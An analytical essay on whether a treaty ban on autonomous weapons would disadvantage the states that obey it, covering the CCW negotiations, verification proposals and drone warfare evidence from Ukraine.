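# Would a ban on autonomous weapons put the states that obey it at a disadvantage?

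## The proposed ban and the argument that rivals would break it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx gun on American warships is an old example. Once sailors switch it on, it finds incoming missiles and shoots at them by itself, because people react too slowly to stop several fast missiles at once. The crew watches and can override it. The American law professors Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), listed Phalanx among the autonomous weapons already in service, along with the Patriot and Iron Dome anti-missile systems. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a person still fires its weapons in real time, even if that person is on another continent.

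A weapon under human control can be made autonomous with few changes. Anderson and Waxman imagined a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first the robot looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. A later model shoots unless the soldier vetoes it. A third shoots on its own and needs permission only when it predicts civilian harm above a set level. The chassis and the gun could stay the same, with only the software changing. Armies also have a practical reason to make these changes, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs no link keeps working.

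Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to ban autonomous weapons by treaty, either all of them (a total ban) or only some, with restrictions on the rest (a partial ban). Opponents argue that rivals would break the ban without being detected, so it would disarm only the states that obeyed it.

### The treaty talks and the Red Cross proposal

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980 that 128 states have ratified. The main text contains general provisions, and five protocols set the rules on particular weapons. One of them bans blinding lasers, and many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol for those. CCW members decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out. The states with the most advanced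 weapons can therefore veto rules on those weapons. A treaty they oppose would have to come from another forum, and they would probably not join it.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, proposed a partial ban. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles or tanks. They could operate only for a limited time, over a limited area and where no civilians are present, and a person would have to be able to step in and switch them off. A Phalanx gun shooting at missiles over open sea would probably stay legal. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations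 that campaigns for new law, reports in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a treaty with the same two tiers of prohibitions and regulations. Critics have mostly argued against a much broader ban.

### The case against a ban

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning both the development and use of fully autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman replied in 2013 that many governments would readily approve such a treaty, but that it would have "little traction among those most likely to develop and use them." Some allies might want the United States to move faster, because they expected its adversaries to have fewer scruples. They also argued that states would never agree on what to prohibit, because autonomy increases in small steps, with no clear line between human-controlled and machine-controlled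 weapons. States that did sign would face the usual temptation to defect, which would be stronger because the same technology drives civilian cars and robots. In their view, a ban on development would also cut off research that might produce weapons that harm fewer civilians.

They also described a disadvantage that would exist even without a treaty. Someone, perhaps in Russia or China, would sooner or later sell a machine that shoots at whoever is firing a gun, without regard to nearby civilians. Such a weapon is far easier to build than a lawful one and could give its user a real edge. The United States and its allies would not field it because they would consider it illegal under existing international humanitarian law. Since law-abiding armies would face this disadvantage anyway, only any further disadvantage created by a ban counts against the ban.

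Anderson and Waxman instead wanted shared norms to develop gradually, starting from each country's own legal reviews of new weapons. They expected these norms to increase the political and diplomatic pressure on adversaries who ignored them. It is not obvious why an informal norm would put that kind of pressure on Russia and a treaty would put none. Part of their answer was that technology would quickly overtake a treaty written too early, but that is an argument for waiting and doesn't show that rivals would cheat.

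*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* contains the fullest official version of the objection. It is a chapter in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body. The commission gave three reasons for opposing a global treaty prohibiting "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems", a far larger class than the one the Red Cross wants to prohibit.

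The first problem was how to define an autonomous weapon. After seven years of UN talks, states had still not agreed on a definition, and the commission doubted that anyone could write a clear one that did not overly constrain existing American capabilities. Some of this difficulty concerns American interests more than wording, since a clear definition might well cover weapons the United States already has. A partial ban eases the problem because negotiators can prohibit weapons aimed at people and leave missile defence alone, but they still have to settle how much human involvement exempts a weapon.

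The commission also saw no feasible way for one state to show another whether a given weapon is autonomous. Verification would require giving inspectors access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would refuse because that would endanger the weapon's security.

The commission's last reason was strategic. It wrote that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" and that the treaty would mainly increase pressure on countries that abide by international law, meaning the United States and its democratic allies. That pressure covers more than disarmament, since a government that never signs could still face criticism at home and from its allies for fielding weapons that others have renounced.

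The evidence that the promises would be empty comes from what Russia and China have done without a treaty. The commission noted that Russia had sent unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria, where they performed poorly, and that China was exporting armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertises as able to carry out autonomous lethal strikes. Neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. This shows that both states want such weapons and keep their procedures secret, so they would have a motive to cheat. Their record under earlier treaties is better evidence of whether they would cheat on a ban after joining it.

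The commission was also less strict about verification elsewhere in the same chapter. It urged Washington to seek statements from Russia and China that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It conceded that nobody could verify such statements, but said they could still be stabilising, because a state that trusts others not to build automated launch systems has less reason to build its own. The commission thus valued unverifiable promises about nuclear launch from the same two rivals whose promises about autonomous weapons it treated as worthless. This difference is defensible, since a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, while an autonomous drone that wins battles is tempting whatever other states do. But the argument against a ban then depends on how much a defector would gain as well as on how hard inspection is.

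Another worry was that differing views on a ban could deepen divisions among America's allies. If some joined while the United States stayed out, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together. In its chapter summary, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended warning allies of this risk. In that scenario, the United States is outside the treaty rather than bound by it.

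The commission left open the possibility of rules on specific types of technology once states could verify compliance. It asked the US departments of defense and energy to develop ways for other countries to gain confidence in how a weapon works without learning its sensitive details. By the commission's reasoning, a narrow ban might therefore be acceptable if compliance could be verified.

### Robert Work's different argument

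Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was the commission's vice-chair. His best-known attack on the campaign was about the breadth of the proposed ban and had little to do with cheating. In a 2019 talk reported in Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'*, he argued that the ban would outlaw even AI systems that help analysts, artillery crews and pilots hit the right target. Such systems would reduce friendly-fire and civilian deaths. In his view, the campaigners were willing to give up those lives to stop an unsupervised, self-targeting weapon that did not exist and that no Western army would want.

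This argument would hold even if every state joined a ban and fully complied, because the loss comes from obeying the ban. Even perfect inspections would not answer it. The commission made a related point when it warned that requiring a human to approve every step of an attack could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons.

Mary Wareham, then the campaign's global coordinator, replied that the treaty would require meaningful human control over the use of force, and so would in effect prohibit only fully autonomous weapons. On that reading, most of Work's examples fall outside the ban, because a program that advises a pilot leaves the decision to the pilot. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports a ban, suggested that Work draft treaty language that would permit the uses he valued and still prevent cheap swarms of small drones from becoming weapons of mass destruction.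 Work also claimed that the weapon does not exist, but by November 2026 activists were saying, according to ABC News, that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflict zones, though they were not in wide use.

### The four premises

The objection about rivals rests on four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Rivals defect. At least one militarily important state builds or uses the weapons that the treaty prohibits.
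2. Detection fails or comes late. The other states do not find out, or find out when it is too late to act.
3. The defector gains. The prohibited weapons bring an advantage that permitted weapons do not cancel out.
4. The others cannot recover. States that kept the ban are unable to catch up or defend themselves before the advantage has done its damage.

The commission argued in detail that rivals' promises would be empty and that nobody could check them. It did much less to show that a violator would gain a lasting advantage. A secret arsenal matters much less if permitted defences can beat the prohibited weapon. Even a successful violation may bring little benefit if the states that obeyed the ban can field their own version within weeks by changing the software of weapons they already hold.

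"Defect" also covers several acts. Cheating means joining a treaty and secretly breaking it, and the commission meant this when it wrote of empty commitments. A holdout never joins, so it breaks no treaty. When Anderson and Waxman said that a treaty would have little traction among the likely users, they were mainly describing holdouts. Withdrawal means leaving lawfully by giving the notice the treaty requires. Under the CCW, a withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice, or later if the state is then at war.

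A rival that refuses to join the ban has no violation to hide, so detecting one is largely not a problem. Other governments can weigh the military advantage it might gain before they sign. They can join anyway and invest in permitted defences, or refuse to join until the rival does. A rival that joins and secretly cheats takes that choice away from them, because they give up the weapon believing that it has done the same. Withdrawal falls between these two cases, because the other states get a warning, but the departing state may have prepared long before announcing its exit.

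### What Russia, India and China say

Of these three, Russia opposes a ban most plainly. In its contribution to the Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, it said it saw no convincing grounds for new prohibitions or for adapting international humanitarian law, which in its view already covers these weapons. It also prefers the CCW, where it has a veto, to any other forum.

India has argued in the UN that a binding instrument would be premature while states lack a common understanding of the weapons, and that a process outside the CCW would duplicate its work. India has not accused anyone of planning to cheat, and in principle a good definition agreed in the CCW could answer its objections.

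China's position is less clear. By 2019 it had endorsed a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons while reserving the right to develop and build them, as Breaking Defense reported. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, runs without any human control through its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. If the ban covered only weapons with all five features, China could sign, comply fully and give up almost nothing, since few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off. Inspectors would never find a violation, because the weakness would lie in the definition. The freedom to develop would matter too, since a state that has built and tested a weapon can start using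 it quickly.

Votes in the UN General Assembly only loosely match these positions. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against and China abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The full Assembly passed a second resolution in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi as voting against and China as abstaining again. India, which had voted against in 2023, is in neither group.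 In the committee's October 2026 vote, 163 states supported the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

None of these votes was on a ban. In the 2025 text the Assembly called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which Stop Killer Robots criticised as too modest. Large majorities for such mild wording are weak evidence of how many states would accept a strict treaty. The votes against are more informative, because Russia and the United States rejected even this wording.

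The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2023. Its reasons for changing its position are clearest from another 2025 vote, on a broader resolution about military AI that it had supported the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats now saw the broader resolution as a step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology.

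The public record offers good evidence that rivals would defect, but mostly by refusing to join a ban. Russia and the United States refuse even to start negotiating binding rules, and India has resisted them. A European government considering a ban has to plan for both a rival and its most powerful ally staying outside the treaty. Public statements cannot show what a state would do in secret after joining. China is the most likely of the large powers to sign something, but the value of its signature would depend mainly on how the treaty defines autonomous weapons.

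### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting them, aiming for a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

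Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The drafting that followed took place in private. The most detailed account comes from Magnus Løvold of the group Lex International, who advocates binding rules. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words not yet agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" to "protocol". Other changes would have limited the new text mainly to clarifying existing law.

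On Friday night the majority made a series of concessions to get Russia and the United States to agree. A "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which now left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the draft contained neither. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also named Israel as an opponent.

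This behaviour fits poorly with the idea that Russia would see a ban as a promise it could break without consequence. If it did, it could have accepted the protocol and ignored it while its more scrupulous rivals complied. Instead, its diplomats argued over individual words late into the night, which suggests that Russia expects a binding text to harm its interests, perhaps by damaging its reputation or limiting its freedom to build the weapons it wants. Russia could still be an unreliable treaty partner, since a government that resists a rule because of its drawbacks may later break it for the same reason.

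The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed it as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. States may still turn the instrument into a binding protocol, but only by another consensus decision, which Russia or the United States could block. Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW.

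## Whether violations could be detected

If a rival did join a ban, the other members would have to judge whether it was complying. They would learn little from looking at its weapons, because a drone that waits for a soldier's approval and one that attacks on its own can have the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead.

### The software problem

The difference between a banned weapon and a permitted one can lie entirely in the software, as with the armed robot that Anderson and Waxman imagined. In a drone that already finds and follows targets, the operator's approval may be one condition that the program checks before it releases the weapon. If a programmer removed that condition, an inspector walking round the drone would see no change. The inspector would have to read the code, which armed forces keep secret because an enemy who knew it could work out how to deceive the weapon.

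Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said in Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?* that inspectors cannot tell by looking whether an unmanned tank, plane or warship needs human permission to fire. Even if they saw the code, he said, there would be "nothing to stop you from upgrading the software" once they had left. Supporters of a ban accept this. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who has long favoured one, wrote in Communications of the ACM's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that a weapon's autonomy may depend on a few lines of code or a switch, which a state could remove before an inspection or add afterwards.

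A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones alone, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and the German physicist Altmann (2024) thinks in *Verification Is Possible* that these countries will not give them up any time soon. Most proposals therefore leave remotely controlled drones legal, which means inspectors could no longer identify a violation by these physical features.

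Nuclear inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting autonomy. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that there is not even an agreed benchmark for deciding whether a system is fully autonomous.

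Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for interpreting neural networks are still too immature to give conclusive evidence. This limitation matters most for the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot predict. It is easier to check whether a person must approve each shot, because ordinary code can determine that, though the code could be changed after the check.

### Inspections and military secrets

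States' reluctance to show their code is an example of a wider obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a state that might secretly arm and a rival that might respond by arming too, or by attacking. For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to give the rival a good chance of catching any cheating, but not so much that the rival gains a large military advantage. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons, for example, also learn how to attack it. Sometimes a level of openness meets both conditions, but when catching cheating would require the inspected state to reveal more than it safely can, no deal is possible.

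After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count without the owners' permission.

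More encouragingly, they find that if inspections exposed cheating and nothing else, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. The monitoring state would know of a violation at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. A method that proves compliance without revealing anything else would therefore be very valuable for a ban, and most technical proposals are meant to provide one.

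Limits on drones are hard to verify. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Drones fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Military drones are hard to tell from civilian ones, so inspections have to be intrusive, and drones are so widely used that intrusive inspections expose many other secrets. States have agreed to almost no controls on such technologies. A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to verify in one respect, because inspectors would have to tell autonomous military drones from other military drones.

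States have also largely stopped agreeing to independent inspection of any sort. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

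### How much detection is enough

The usual standard for verification is that it should find a militarily significant violation in time for the other members to respond. It can therefore miss a secret test of ten autonomous drones, which would break the treaty without changing who would win a war. But if a state prepares a hundred thousand, the others need to find out early enough to catch up or build defences.

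The chance of detection also affects whether a state cheats, though credible penalties can make up for weak inspections. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and let p be the chance of detection. The expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when p exceeds G/(G + L). With the invented values G = 4 and L = 6, the threshold is 40 percent, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating. If the other members would hardly react, so that L was only 1, the threshold would rise to 80 percent.

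Here p is the chance of detection over the full duration of the violation. If a secret programme ran a hypothetical 5 percent risk of exposure each month, and the months were independent, the risk over a year would be 46 percent, enough to deter the state in the first example. A software change made just before an attack would run almost no risk of exposure.

The formula leaves out this kind of breakout because it assumes that the penalty arrives while it still matters. A state that converts its drones at the start of a war may have its gain before anyone can react, and by then it may care little about sanctions. Coe and Vaynman similarly assume that a state makes only modest progress in any short period, which gives its rival time to respond. That assumption fits poorly with a fleet that needs only new software. They find that faster arming calls for closer monitoring. The formula also equates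 detection with proof, although an accused government would deny the charge. It covers only the cheat's incentives, and sanctions would not restore territory a country had lost to prohibited weapons.

### Records of human control

The most detailed scheme for checking a ban dates from 2013. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who support a ban. They conceded that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They proposed instead that states prove, after the fact, that a human had ordered each attack. It would work roughly like this:

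1. The operator and the commander responsible for the attack each hold a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon will not work without the keys.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the control console saves the video on the screen, a view of the operator's hands and the command itself. The state keeps this record.
3. A tamper-proof device on the console, called a "glass box" because its design is public, computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
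4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs the moment of firing for itself.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. If an attack looks suspicious, they ask the state for the original record and check that it matches.

This would expose a registered weapon that fired without an earlier command and a state that doctored its records. It largely avoids the conflict between openness and secrecy, because inspectors normally hold only meaningless strings of characters. In his 2024 update, Altmann suggested that inspectors wait some months before asking for a record, so that it could no longer help an enemy, but not much longer than a year. They could choose attacks to check at random or follow up warning signs, such as drones that react faster than a human could or a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible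 number of operators could control. Drones that destroy themselves on impact would have to send their data back first, and the rules for these drones still need to be worked out.

A state could evade the scheme by building unregistered drones. It could also have an operator approve targets so quickly that human control meant little, and the record would still show a genuine command. Altmann himself says that researchers still need to study systematically how states could cheat.

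The records cover only the use of weapons, which is a more serious gap. A state could hold autonomous software in reserve for years and leave no suspicious record until it attacked. Gubrud and Altmann replied that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing without human control, and that such testing is hard to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud added that national intelligence services should notice any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. This is plausible for a new kind of weapon, but less convincing for a drone that already tracks targets and leaves only the final decision to a person, because an army can lawfully test most of the same software.

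The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence rejected a ban as unverifiable, but in 2021 it recommended research into a scheme very similar to the one Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013. Weapons would produce operating records that outsiders could authenticate. Other states that suspected a violation could call a challenge inspection at short notice to spot-check those records. This would catch the same violations as the 2013 scheme, but it would also miss hidden weapons. An authentic record may also be incomplete if the weapon has a mode that records nothing. Gubrud and Altmann partly dealt with that by having the box on the weapon sense each shot independently.

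The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but inspectors have never carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

### Evidence from the battlefield

Investigators can find evidence of whether a drone chose its own target even if the attacker keeps no records. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposed examining how drones behave in combat and taking apart the ones that crash. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly chose its target itself. A drone without a specialised AI chip probably did not, but having one proves little, since a drone under human control may use the chip to process images. A state could defeat these tests by encrypting the software, adding an unused radio or making the drone self-destruct.

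Ukraine has already tried this kind of forensic work. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators studied the wreck and others like it, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to a New York Times story cited in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The finding became public seven weeks after the attack, which is quick for arms control. But it came from Russia's enemy, and a treaty would need a neutral body to confirm it.

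Another case took much longer to become public. In June 2026 the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center described a trial in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to an AI mode that attacked any target it found in a set area. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reported that the trial had taken place two years earlier. No treaty prohibited the trial and no inspectors were looking for it, so the delay is weak evidence of how a treaty organisation would perform. Still, the trial became public only because the manufacturer chose to disclose it.

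A drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that this makes violations easier to deny. Compulsory records would change that, because a state that could not produce the record of an attack would already be in breach. But a state that complied would be at a military disadvantage when its links were jammed, because its operators could not approve shots.

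### Factories and numbers

Treaty members could also monitor drone production. The model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had about 250 inspectors when Breaking Defense described its work. Chlorine and other dangerous chemicals have legitimate uses, as small drones do, so its inspectors monitor an industry they cannot shut down. Irakli Beridze, who used to work at the organisation, told Breaking Defense that AI could search parts orders and social media for signs of secret drone production. He also said that the chemical treaty would not have worked without the industry's cooperation, and drone makers might take years to agree to cooperate.

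Factory inspections could reveal a large undeclared production line or an unusual model, such as a drone with no radio receiver, but not the software an army later loads onto ordinary drones. A small workshop is also easier to hide than a chemical plant.

Scharre thought that the scale of a serious violation could solve much of this problem. A country might secretly build a few hundred lethal mini-drones, he said, but it could not hide millions, and they would be a serious threat only in vast numbers. Inspectors would not need the code to tell that so many drones were autonomous, since humans cannot review a million targets. This fits the standard of military significance well, because only small violations would escape notice.

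The war in Ukraine has weakened the second part of his argument. Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, and pilots control many of them one at a time. A huge stockpile therefore no longer shows that a state plans to use autonomous weapons. Inspectors would have to compare the number of drones with the number of trained operators, or watch how many fly at once. Even a large simultaneous attack would not prove that the drones were autonomous, because they may be following GPS routes that people set in advance. A limit on the total number of armed drones would be easier to check, but it would restrict weapons that armies now depend on.

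### Tamper-resistant chips

Recent proposals would put the check inside the weapon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an added secure processor that could prove what software the chip runs. A state could then show that its drone needs a human decision before attacking, without revealing the rest of the drone's code. In one version the processor only reports. A state could stop the reports at any time, but other states would notice and could do the same. In a stricter version the chip blocks prohibited software.

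Aarne and Petrie call the military use of their idea "quite speculative". They do not know how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins, or how foreign inspectors could check the installation without learning too much about the drone. Their figures for factory testing again show that large violations are easier to find. If testers examine one in every thousand devices at random, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same arithmetic, the chance is under 10 percent if 100 devices are compromised and over 99 percent if 5,000 are.

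*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware that would apply treaty rules inside the weapon even when it has no communications. The weapon's owner could still replace the hardware. Governments would also hesitate to install a device if anyone outside their chain of command could use it to disable their weapons in a war.

A related proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), would give each warhead a cryptographic "passport" so that states could check compliance with a treaty without revealing secrets. This approach suits warheads better than autonomy, because a state has to build each warhead but can copy a targeting program onto thousands of drones.

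None of these methods yet gives reliable warning of a software breakout. If states accepted them, together they could make it hard to hide long programmes, large special-purpose arsenals and repeated use in war.

### The pledge on nuclear launch

The commission thought that a pledge to keep nuclear launch in human hands could be stabilising even though nobody could check it. It called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it was describing an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise would change nothing.

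That description fits nuclear launch fairly well. In the formula, G is small and may be negative, because automating the launch endangers the owner too. With G = 1 and L = 6, a 15 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. The commission acknowledged that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers might automate launch anyway, and that a political agreement would probably not change their minds.

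Altmann expects that fear of a rival's faster progress will push states to deploy autonomous weapons on the battlefield. A pledge not to deploy them could ease that fear even without full verification. But the more a state could gain militarily by cheating, the less likely it would be to keep a promise that nobody could check.

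## What a state that kept the ban would lose in battle

How much a state would gain by breaking the ban depends on what an autonomous weapon can do that a permitted one cannot. Removing the human decision has three main military benefits: the weapon keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, it reacts faster than a person could, and one operator can launch many weapons without choosing a target for each. A state that kept the ban would still get part of each benefit, because it could automate almost everything a weapon does except choosing the target.

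### What each kind of ban would take away

The table compares a total ban with a partial one of the kind the Red Cross has proposed.

| Advantage | Lost under a total ban | Lost under a partial ban | Kept under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jamming | Drones that search for targets without a link | Those that hunt people, and perhaps the rest | Drones that home in on a target a person chose; drones steered through optical fibre |
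| Fast reaction | Missile defences that fire by themselves | Automatic guns aimed at people | Interceptors that a person releases |
| More weapons per operator | Swarms that pick their own targets | Swarms that hunt people | Swarms that fly themselves but wait for a person to approve targets |

A total ban would weaken missile defence the most. An anti-ship missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in 28 seconds, and a crew facing several of them could not approve each shot. Read literally, the ban would outlaw the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can track and fire at such missiles automatically.

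Slower threats leave time for a person to approve the attack. The Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone highlights an incoming drone from up to two kilometres away. The operator checks the target by eye and presses a button, and the interceptor flies at it on its own. According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, adding this guidance did not change the drone's price. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) puts the success rate of AI-assisted interceptors as high as 95 percent. That figure is a best case from a pro-Ukrainian outlet, but it suggests that drone defences can still work when they require human approval.

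The number of weapons one person can manage depends on what that person has to do. Flying a small attack drone by hand occupies a pilot for the whole flight. If the drone flies itself and the operator only approves targets, at a hypothetical 30 seconds each, one operator can approve 120 an hour. That would be enough for most fighting, but in a mass attack where 1,000 drones found targets within the same minute, the army would need 500 operators to approve them all in a minute. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that such human control is largely an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, an army could keep nearly all the advantage of a swarm while formally obeying the ban.

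Jamming poses a harder problem for a partial ban. The Red Cross would let autonomous weapons attack tanks, but it would also require that a person be able to step in and switch them off. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive the order to switch off. Read strictly, the proposal would prohibit autonomous anti-tank drones wherever their links are jammed, which is where autonomy helps them most. Negotiators could instead accept a short time limit and a small search area as a substitute for the link. Their choice would strongly affect how much a partial ban weakened the states that obeyed it.

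### Guidance in the last stage of flight

The best evidence on jamming comes from Ukraine, in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The system that has changed the fighting most is last-stage guidance, which works as follows:

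1. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy by watching its video. If jamming cuts the link on the way, one common system holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.
2. The pilot finds a target on the screen, checks it and flips a switch.
3. A small computer on the drone takes over. One algorithm follows the target in the image while another steers.
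4. The drone flies into the target even if the link is dead. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone can lock on to its target from about a kilometre away, so the jammer no longer stops it. One company, The Fourth Law, fits small drones with a lock-on module that costs about $50 to $100.

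Bondar reports that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so an army needs one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. These rates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the systems, and a strike anywhere within a reasonable distance of the chosen point counts as a hit. The gain is smaller for the best pilots, who hit 30–50 percent of the time without help. If guidance brings them to the same 70–80 percent, they would hit 1.4 to 2.7 times as often.

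A person chose the target in every one of these strikes, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here, and even a total ban would leave it legal. Opponents of a ban can cite these figures to show how much autonomy is worth, but a state that obeyed the ban could keep this gain, the largest measured in Ukraine.

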